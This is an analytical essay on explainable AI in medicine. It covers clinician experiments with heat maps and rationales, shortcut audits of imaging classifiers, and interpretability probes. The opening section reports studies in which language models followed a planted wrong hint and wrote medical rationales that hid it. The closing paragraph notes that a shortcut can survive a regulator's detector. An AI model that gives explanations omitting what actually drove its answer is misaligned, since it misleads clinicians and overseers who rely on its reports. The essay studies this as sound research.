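*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports both tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. All three models have since been superseded. For the deletion test, each model listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer.

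This figure probably understates how much the quoted facts mattered. If a question includes fever, low blood pressure and high lactate, a model may use all three and still diagnose sepsis if any one is removed. Afolabi and colleagues accept that their test gives only a lower bound.

They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and take this as a likely sign of unfaithful reasoning. But ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct, and in all three models the deletions spoiled more answers than they corrected, lowering overall accuracy by one to five points.

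Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six mostly smaller models on 150 similar questions. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, and removing a concept from the question changed the answer 23.3% of the time. One question described a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini cited both the facial features and the heart defect, but only removing the heart defect changed its answer.

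However, that answer also changed when the researchers reworded the question without altering the facts. Some of the changes that Bolla and colleagues attribute to a missing concept may likewise be random. OpenBioLLM, the least accurate of the six models, gave its usual answer in only 73% of repeated runs. Its answer would therefore differ from the usual one about 27% of the time by chance alone, close to the 28% that Bolla and colleagues measured after deletions.

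The same problem affects Bolla and colleagues' finding that cited concepts mattered less often for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). They suspect that the models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. The gap could equally arise because easy questions contain several clues to the right answer, while a model with low confidence changes its answer after any edit. Deletions did change answers more often on the harder questions.

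Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Some of this difference may be due to wording, since one model's own lists overlapped by only 3% to 14% when it answered the same question again. Still, a hospital that gets the same diagnosis from two models should not take this as proof that they reached it for the same reasons.

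Adding a hint is a better test, because the researchers know what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct:

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the hinted option |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 27% | 74% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 17% | 80% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | 15% | 85% |

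ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases, but doing so did not make it better at resisting the hint. It is perhaps unsurprising that systems trained to be helpful follow an instruction-like hint, but an explanation that gives medical reasons for the hinted answer and omits the hint is clearly unfaithful. In a separate test, the models ignored a subtler cue, a run of examples in which the right answer was always option B.

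Afolabi and colleagues also describe a 2025 benchmark, MedOmni-45°, which tested medical reasoning under seven kinds of hint. No model combined good performance with openness about the hints and resistance to them. The 2026 review of clinical reasoning cites work outside medicine by Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), who found that models invented rationales after the fact even without planted hints, at rates that varied widely between models.

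Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these tests. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites the objection that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and a study finding that the measured rate depends on how researchers detect a mention. The objection has some merit, since a rationale can leave something out and still report other steps correctly. But when the hint changed a right answer to a wrong one, the rationale omitted the most important factor in that answer.

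A doctor can still check the medical facts in a written rationale, but the rationale is much less useful for judging whether the model was misled. For example, a referral letter that wrongly suggests pneumonia could act like one of the planted hints, and the model's rationale might then cite the patient's cough and fever without mentioning the letter.

Manufacturers could test for this before sale. The FDA has asked for views on that stage in its discussion paper on generative devices. A manufacturer could add a wrong diagnosis to the referral letters in past cases with known outcomes, then count how often the model's answer changes and how often its rationale mentions the letter. The test needs no access to the model's internals, so a hospital could repeat it on its own records after every update.

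## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

An explanation can improve a decision only if it helps the clinician tell good advice from bad. Supporters of a duty to explain expect, for example, that an attribution could lead a doctor to discount a sepsis alert because the patient takes steroids. Researchers have tested this idea by giving clinicians predictions with and without explanations, and in some experiments they deliberately made the predictions wrong. Explanations often helped a little when the predictions were right, but did little to protect clinicians from wrong ones.

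### Accuracy, reliance, confidence and time

Experiments on explanations measure four outcomes. Accuracy is how often clinicians reach the right answer. Appropriate reliance means following the software when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The third outcome is clinicians' self-reported confidence in their own decisions and trust in the software, and the fourth is how long they take to decide.

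Accuracy can rise while reliance gets worse. If the software is right in a share p of cases, then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r,

where a is how often clinicians are right when the software is right, and r is how often they are right when it is wrong. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time, and a persuasive explanation raises a from 85% to 90% but lowers r from 50% to 30%. Accuracy rises from 81.5% to 84%, although clinicians now correct only three in ten of the software's errors instead of five. At a hospital where the software is right only 70% of the time, the same explanation would lower accuracy from 74.5% to 72%.

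Few studies measure enough to detect such a trade-off. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Only five measured the clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together.

Some researchers measure trust instead. The 2024 review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* reports that four of seven medical imaging studies linked explanations to greater trust. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (2024) started from the hypothesis that radiologists would use recommendations more often if they could see the reasoning behind them. Greater trust and use improve decisions only if the recommendations are correct.

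### Heat maps from accurate and biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) report a large randomised experiment that deliberately included bad advice. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

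According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians assessed two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions, and finally one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The predictions came from a reasonably accurate model in three of the six AI cases and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

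One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers trained a network to recognise age and presented it to the clinicians as a pneumonia model. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another model that predicted heart failure in overweight patients, with heat maps that highlighted body fat. These maps showed the age or body fat that the models relied on, so they gave clinicians the kind of warning that supporters of a duty to explain hope for.

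| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Accurate model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Accurate model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, far more than the accurate model raised it. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. Adding heat maps to the accurate model raised accuracy by another 1.5 points, a small difference given the width of the confidence intervals. With the biased models, heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

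The experiment therefore leaves open the possibility that heat maps help against biased advice, because a gain of 7.2 points would undo almost two-thirds of the harm. But clinicians who had the maps still clearly did worse than they had without any AI. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected participants to notice the problem, because the maps highlighted only irrelevant parts of the X-ray. Many real shortcuts, such as the drainage tube beside a collapsed lung, would be harder to spot.

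Heat maps may also communicate this kind of fault poorly. A map shows where a model responded but not to what, so a clinician could mistake a coloured patch over the collarbone for imprecision. The researchers suggested that text descriptions might be more helpful, according to Healthcare Dive.

### Arrows, boxes and example images

The results look better when someone has marked the abnormality correctly and the advice is right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 223 physicians in the United States and Canada eight chest X-rays, each with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. For each physician, half of the X-rays also had arrows pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis. On the six X-rays that could be analysed, the arrows raised the accuracy of internists and emergency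 physicians by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be due to chance, though they made so few mistakes that they had little room to improve. The arrows hardly changed anyone's confidence.

However, a senior radiologist had prepared all the advice and drawn all the arrows, and every suggested diagnosis was correct. Gaube and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice, so a physician who accepted every suggestion without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore could not distinguish better judgement from a greater tendency to accept advice. In their earlier experiment with the same X-rays, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice.

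A different experiment, in 2022, included wrong advice. In it, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, received eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a fictitious program, two of which were wrong. Each physician saw one of two kinds of explanation, assigned at random: boxes around the areas that supposedly mattered, or the patient's X-ray next to a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. Three radiologists had prepared both kinds.

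| Outcome | Boxes | Example images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes were clearly better when the advice was right. When it was wrong, about three in four answers were wrong with either kind of explanation. Two of the eight patients had a collapsed lung. When the program identified it, 95% of the physicians' answers were correct, but when the program suggested pneumonia instead, only 23% were. No group worked without advice, so some physicians might have made the same mistake on their own.

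By the formula above, doctors who saw boxes would be more accurate overall than those who saw example images whenever the program was right more than a quarter of the time. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise that its boxes make doctors more accurate than example images do, although doctors using the boxes corrected fewer than one in four of the program's errors. Doctors who saw boxes also adopted the program's answer more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. They did not report significantly more confidence or rate the advice as significantly more useful, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the effect.

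### What the favourable studies have in common

Some favourable studies compare clinicians working alone with clinicians who have both a prediction and an explanation. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians each judged whether treatment would control lung cancer in ten patients, first without help and then with a model's prediction and SHAP values. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. They recognised 87% of the patients whose cancer would be controlled, up from 72%, but were slightly worse at recognising the others. The improvement could have come from the prediction, the SHAP values or a second look at the same patient. The model was a logistic regression, so its weights might have served as the explanation without SHAP.

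Including a stage in which clinicians see only the AI's prediction can show how little an explanation adds. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The map added one correct answer for every 125 scans, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only stage, the researchers could have attributed the whole six-point gain to explainable AI.

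Other studies, like that of Gaube and colleagues, leave out wrong advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) tested how emergency physicians respond to alerts about a collapsed lung, using only X-rays that the software had read correctly. The paper acknowledges that its results "cannot speak to automation bias" under realistic conditions. Such a study can show that clinicians benefit from correct advice, but not whether they would notice an error.

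Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. This count does not weight the studies by size or quality, but it suggests that a regulator cannot assume a benefit. In three of the studies they reviewed, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, explanations of wrong answers made clinicians trust the software less, as useful explanations should.

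### Explanations in words

Language models can give explanations that look more like a colleague's. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, a model that newer ones have since overtaken, in one of these formats:

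- a diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- the five most likely diagnoses, each with a brief justification;
- a diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale.

Radiologists who saw the AI's rationale were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the experiment included wrong advice and a group that saw predictions without explanations.

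However, part of the gain may have come from more accurate advice, since GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when it wrote a rationale and 15 when it did not. The rationale still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But it had no significant effect in the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out cases where the AI's support mattered more.

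The researchers conclude that rationales help physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures give this little support. Radiologists followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with a rationale, and between 25% and 31% of those that came without one. The benefit probably came mainly from cases in which GPT-4 was right. Radiologists over-relied most on the list of five diagnoses, following its top suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong. This is surprising because doctors normally use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.

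A radiologist can check the medical claims in GPT-4's rationale against the scan, whether or not they reflect how GPT-4 reached its answer. An explanation of a risk score is harder to check because it concerns how the model weighed the inputs. Putting that explanation into words may still make it easier to use. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) cites 2025 work by Hur and colleagues in which natural-language explanations outperformed raw SHAP scores for clinical decisions. However, putting a misleading SHAP value into words does not correct it and may make it more persuasive.

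### Why explanations often fail to prevent errors

Clinicians can show automation bias, or undue deference to automated advice, whether or not the advice comes with an explanation. In the experiment with arrows, Gaube and colleagues told some physicians that the advice came from an AI system and others that the same advice came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists who thought it came from AI were 0.32 points more confident in their diagnoses on a seven-point scale.

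Clinicians may also treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that a program is competent. This would explain why physicians accepted answers faster when the program drew a box around part of a lung, even when the answers were wrong. The fraud analysts studied by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues likewise became more confident with SHAP values but no more accurate. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), an interview study on cancer staging, the explanation that best matched clinical reasoning inspired the most trust. It may have deserved that trust, but an explanation can be plausible to a doctor without being faithful to how the model produced its output.

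Researchers can test whether an explanation's content influences clinicians by changing the explanation but keeping the advice the same. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes such a test for insulin doses. The researchers randomly reassigned the contribution scores among the inputs, so that the explanation no longer made sense, and did not tell the clinicians. If clinicians accept a dose as readily with the scrambled explanation as with the real one, the explanation's content is not what persuades them.

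Checking an explanation takes time as well. GPT-4's rationales averaged 189 words, about three times the length of its plain answers. In the cancer staging interviews, the most detailed explanation took the most mental effort to use. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which a time limit made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone, but not when they had AI, because they relied on its advice. This reliance helps if the advice is right, but it also fits the FDA's view that urgency increases automation bias. The clinicians who most need to check an alert may therefore be the least able to do so.

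Even with enough time, clinicians need something to check the explanation against. An explanation helps them spot errors only if it tends to look worse when the prediction is wrong. In terms of odds,

odds that the prediction is right = previous odds × (s₁ / s₀),

where s₁ is the share of right predictions that come with a plausible explanation, and s₀ is the same share for wrong predictions. Take an invented model that is right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. If 90% of its right predictions and 60% of its wrong ones have plausible heat maps, seeing a plausible map raises the odds to 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%. An implausible map lowers the odds to 1 to 1, because it accompanies 10% of right predictions and 40% of wrong ones. The implausible map is much more informative, but only for a clinician who recognises it as implausible and knows what that implies.

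Many clinicians may not know that AI models can be systematically biased. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of the participants in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues were unaware of this. If they saw a heat map on the bones, they had little reason to suspect a fault in the model. The EU's AI Act will require manufacturers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which educational interventions did not change clinicians' trust in AI.

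Some false alarms almost inevitably come with a plausible explanation. A sepsis model tends to raise false alerts for patients who look septic, with a fast heart rate and high lactate. Even a faithful attribution that lists these values will look much the same as it does for a true alert, so s₁/s₀ is close to 1 and the nurse learns very little from it. The exception is a nurse who knows another cause for one of the values, as in the steroid example.

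Experienced clinicians have more of this knowledge. In two studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, experienced clinicians were less likely than their less experienced colleagues to follow wrong advice. They also tend to trust the software less, which protects them from its errors but makes them miss some of its correct suggestions. When a hospital uses AI to support staff without specialist training, such as a junior doctor reading X-rays at night, the people who benefit most from correct advice are also the least able to recognise wrong advice.

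### From experiments to a legal rule

Most of this evidence comes from outside normal care. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025, of which 26 were surveys, 17 took place in simulated settings and only two took place in real clinical environments. Twelve used a simulated AI system whose output the researchers controlled. A clinician reading a vignette cannot examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and a wrong answer harms no one. But the clinician also has no alarms, interruptions or waiting patients, so it is unclear whether explanations would work better or worse on a ward.

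Clinicians in these experiments also saw far more AI errors, or far fewer, than they might with a real product. Half of the AI cases in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues came from biased models, while Gaube and colleagues included no wrong advice. Clinicians might learn which alerts to distrust over months of use, but only one study in the review followed them over time, and none gave them feedback on how well they had used the software.

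Experience in live care suggests that clinicians can also rely on software too little. Jackson and colleagues cite two deployments, one of them a randomised trial on preventing blood clots in hospitalised children, in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own judgement. Patient outcomes did not change. Explanations that persuade clinicians to accept correct advice could help in such cases, but these deployments do not show whether better explanations would have changed the clinicians' minds or whether patients would then have benefited.

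Small samples make it hard to rule out a modest benefit. Judging by the interval that Jabbour and colleagues report, an experiment of the same design would need more than 4,000 clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.3 points with biased models. The lung cancer study had 20 physicians. In a study of that size, finding no significant effect would be very weak evidence that explanations don't help, and an apparent benefit could easily be much larger than the true one.

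Satisfaction ratings are weaker evidence still. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a 2025 review, finds that health professionals are most interested in explanations of individual predictions, including how certain the model is and which similar cases it has seen. Developers should take these preferences seriously, because clinicians may ignore software they dislike. But clinicians may want an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the studies it covers, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight is a survey of 97 clinicians who rated heat maps highly for clarity and trustworthiness, and another tested people who were not experts.

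The evidence therefore does not yet justify requiring an explanation for every prediction on the grounds that explanations prevent medical errors. It would not justify banning explanations either, since some helped clinicians use correct advice. Arguments based on consent or the right to contest a diagnosis do not depend on these experiments, because patients may be entitled to information even if it does not make doctors more accurate.

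A narrower rule would be easier to defend. If a manufacturer presents an explanation as a safeguard against its model's errors, a regulator could require a trial that compares the prediction alone with the prediction plus the explanation. The trial would have to include wrong predictions about as often as they occur in practice and report separately how often clinicians caught them. If the model is right 95% of the time, a clinician would see about one error in 20 cases, so the trial would need many more cases per clinician than the eight or nine in the chest X-ray experiments.

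## Whether explanations expose faulty models

Even some critics of using explanations at the bedside, including Ghassemi and colleagues, accept that developers can use them to look for faults before a product goes on sale. In published audits, explanations have helped people who already had some idea of what was wrong, but they have been much less useful for finding a shortcut that nobody suspected.

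### The COVID-19 classifiers

In 2020 several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the groups had taken their positive and negative X-rays from different sources, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks learned.

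The positive images in the first dataset were 408 X-rays collected from scientific papers and websites, while the negative ones came from a single American hospital. In the second dataset, both kinds came from the same region of Spain. A network trained on the first dataset lost half of its predictive performance on the second, and one trained on the second also did badly on the first. The problem persisted with simpler networks, and when an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. These external tests suggested that the networks relied on shortcuts, but could not show what the shortcuts were.

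Saliency maps suggested which features the model might have relied on. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, and the style of these letters differed between sources. They also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart.

The researchers then trained image generators to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. The generators made the lungs whiter or darker, as real disease would, but they also added or removed letters and changed the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class.

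The most direct evidence came from editing images by hand. Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray shifted the predictions in the expected direction, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

The audit by DeGrave and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. The maps narrowed the search, but the researchers already had good reason to suspect shortcuts because they knew how the datasets had been assembled. The maps alone would not have proved that the letters mattered.

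The audit also shows that external validation can miss shortcuts that work in more than one hospital. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam even on images from other hospitals. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a model that relies on sex will keep some of its accuracy in external validation. Such a test would have missed the asthma rule in the pneumonia models for a similar reason.

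Auditors can also look for shortcuts in the data without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each test for one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a network can separate a collection's positive images from its negative ones, the property it tests is a possible shortcut. COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, had shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither. The method can only find shortcuts in properties that someone has thought to test.

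### The dermatology audit

A later audit relied on generated images and doctors instead of heat maps. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, examined five programs that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes, two of them smartphone apps for consumers. The final version appeared as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023). The audit had five steps:

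1. For each classifier, the researchers trained a generative model to edit a photograph until the classifier rated it more benign or more malignant. They designed the training so that the model would change only what affected the rating.
2. They discarded edits that failed to change the prediction or that looked artificial.
3. Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of benign and malignant versions, in random order and without knowing which was which. They said which looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.
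4. The researchers counted how often each difference appeared, and in which direction, for each classifier.
5. They checked one finding directly, by shifting the colours of 20,260 images and running the classifiers again.

All five classifiers responded mainly to darker pigment in the lesion, and nearly always in the way a dermatologist would. But some also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and the photograph's colour balance. A pinker image shifted one classifier's prediction towards benign and another's towards malignant, so a change of lighting could alter a patient's result. Darker surrounding skin shifted predictions towards melanoma, most noticeably in a classifier trained only on light skin. The researchers could not tell whether that classifier had responded to skin tone or to lighting, because the generative model may change both at once.

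The researchers think saliency maps would have missed most of these features, which overlap or extend over the whole image. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), the study's senior co-author, Roxana Daneshjou, says that such findings give developers a chance to correct a model before patients encounter it.

The method still depends on what people can see and put into words. Colour was the only feature the researchers could change cleanly enough to test on its own. Ordinary testing had also revealed a problem, since none of the five classifiers did well on photographs from Stanford clinics, which were not in their training data. But a developer could not have learned from that test to look at the lighting.

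In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), part of a Google team, report using a similar method on photographs of the eye. The model tended to predict lower levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, when eyeliner was thicker. Women tend to have lower levels than men and wear more make-up. A heat map would have marked the eyelid, and a doctor might have assumed the model was detecting pale skin.

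### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Both sets of auditors expected to find something. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when users have no such suspicion. They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, in knee X-rays and in photographs of dogs. The shortcuts included a striped pattern, a blurred background and a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of all children before puberty. They called a network faulty if adding a shortcut to a clean image switched the prediction to the class associated with that shortcut more than 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

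They then compared each network's heat maps for tagged images with an ideal map that marked only the tag. A similarity of 1 would be a perfect match:

| Method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, sound network | Knees, faulty network | Knees, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
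| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The maps highlighted the tag, but they did so almost as strongly when the network ignored it. An auditor who saw a highlighted tag would therefore have to remove it and run the model again before concluding that the model relied on it. The auditor would also have to include tagged images, because a map of an untagged X-ray cannot highlight a tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

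Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who saw only the faulty classifier's predictions gave it a median score of 4 out of 5. Those who also saw an explanation, but had no warning about shortcuts, gave it 3, which showed more doubt but was not a rejection. Only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. These participants had received a warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names. Someone therefore had to name the shortcut before TCAV could test for it.

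Professional auditors would have more time and training than these participants, and dog breeds are a poor substitute for X-rays. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. But even good maps take considerable work to use. *RoentMod* (2025), which edits chest X-rays to test for shortcuts, notes that experts have to review large sets of saliency maps by hand.

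### Race in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on data from other hospitals, but neither experts nor heat maps could locate the signal they used.

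The researchers tried to find out how the networks made their predictions. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Removing the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, made little difference. The researchers describe the saliency maps as "non-contributory" because no region consistently mattered. When they covered the highlighted areas, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. In most cases, one-ninth of the image was nearly as informative as the whole. The networks also did well on filtered images that the radiologists could not recognise as X-rays.

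The maps may still have been faithful, since no heat map can single out information that is spread throughout an image.

Using generated images, Lang and Cole-Lewis found that predictions of race were associated with the apparent position of the collarbones, which differs between patients who stand for an X-ray and those who lie in bed. In their dataset, the racial mix also differed between standing and lying patients. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, not an established cause. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted race less accurately and did not transfer well between institutions. The predictions seemed to depend on other known differences between the racial groups.

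Training a network to recognise race from medical images shows that the images contain that information, but not that a network trained to find pneumonia uses it. Gichoya and colleagues recommend checking performance separately by race, sex and age, which a regulator can do without knowing how the model recognises these characteristics.

### A bias that a faithful explanation would have missed

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues exposed one of the best-known cases of racial bias in American health care by comparing an algorithm's predictions with patients' health. Hospitals and insurers used the commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm used predicted cost of care as a substitute for need, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Removing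 the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes the case among documented failures of accountability.

SHAP values would probably not have revealed this problem, which came from the choice of what to predict. The algorithm did not use race, and an accurate explanation would have included earlier costs, diagnoses and medication, which all look sensible. A model card that stated the prediction target could have prompted someone to ask whether it was appropriate, but measuring the harm required the algorithm's scores, health records and the patients' race. As with the Epic Sepsis Model, outsiders did not need to know how the model weighted its inputs.

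### Looking inside the network

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly searched for shortcuts in a model's internal signals. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites those signals as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. If h is the model's internal signal and ĥ is the version rebuilt from the feature strengths z, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z),

where Ω is a penalty for using many features at once. People, or a language model, then look at the images or words that activate each feature most and give it a name. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) explains the appeal: SHAP identifies the inputs that mattered, while these features may show which concepts the model has learned. A feature that responds to plastic tubes would separate the drain from the collapsed lung beside it, which a heat map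 cannot do.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 1,152 chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. They took the 120 internal features that best separated the two groups and asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, how likely each was to be a false cue. Without labels for drains, Claude picked out features for tubes, electrode leads, printed text and image borders.

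The researchers used these features to retrain the classifier's last step so that it relied on them less. They divided cases into four groups, by whether there was a collapsed lung and whether there was a drain, and measured accuracy in whichever group did worst. This accuracy was 33.3% before the correction and at least 56% with the best versions of it, about the same as with training on balanced data.

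This is the strongest evidence so far that an auditor could find a medical shortcut without naming it first, though one of the two prompts was a question about tubes and the other mentioned medical equipment. The corrected classifier still performed poorly, since guessing would give about 50%. Each group in the test had only 25 patients, so a single patient could change a group's result by four percentage points.

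A similar method works on text. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) looked for features that respond to templates, separators and standard phrases in hospital discharge notes. They subtracted those features while training models to predict death within 30 days, and the predictions improved. They also scored how much each feature contributed to a prediction. On 30 notes, ranking the features by these scores gave almost the same order as ranking them by the measured effect of removing each one, with a correlation of 0.976. Few medical studies check the faithfulness of their heat maps or SHAP lists this directly.

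Many sparse autoencoder features have no clear meaning. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), which predicts the outcomes of clinical trials, only 46% of features received a name that passed a standard test, and 25% passed a harder one. Ordinary neurons did much worse, at 25% and 7%. An auditor who reads only the named features could therefore overlook a shortcut among the rest. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) recovered 87.8% of a medical image model's performance with ten features, but those ten might not include a rare shortcut.

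Finding a feature also does not prove that the model relies on it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a component that focused on text in the corner of 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they disabled it in a diagnostic classifier, 5% of the diagnoses changed, but no more often on those X-rays than on the others. Disabling two more components changed 10%, again with no clear difference between the two groups of X-rays.

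The researchers conclude that the classifier also stores the text signal elsewhere, and that tests of its output cannot detect the problem. The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the text hardly affects the diagnosis. An auditor could decide between the two explanations by erasing the text and comparing the diagnoses before and after. The researchers did erase the text, but they did so to see where the component's attention moved.

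Manufacturers could also defeat an internal test, even unintentionally. Fel and colleagues trained a network on bird photographs while removing its simplest internal signal for the background. Two standard detectors then performed close to chance, but a more flexible one still recovered the background almost perfectly. A regulator that always used the same detector could pass a model that still stored the shortcut in a different form.

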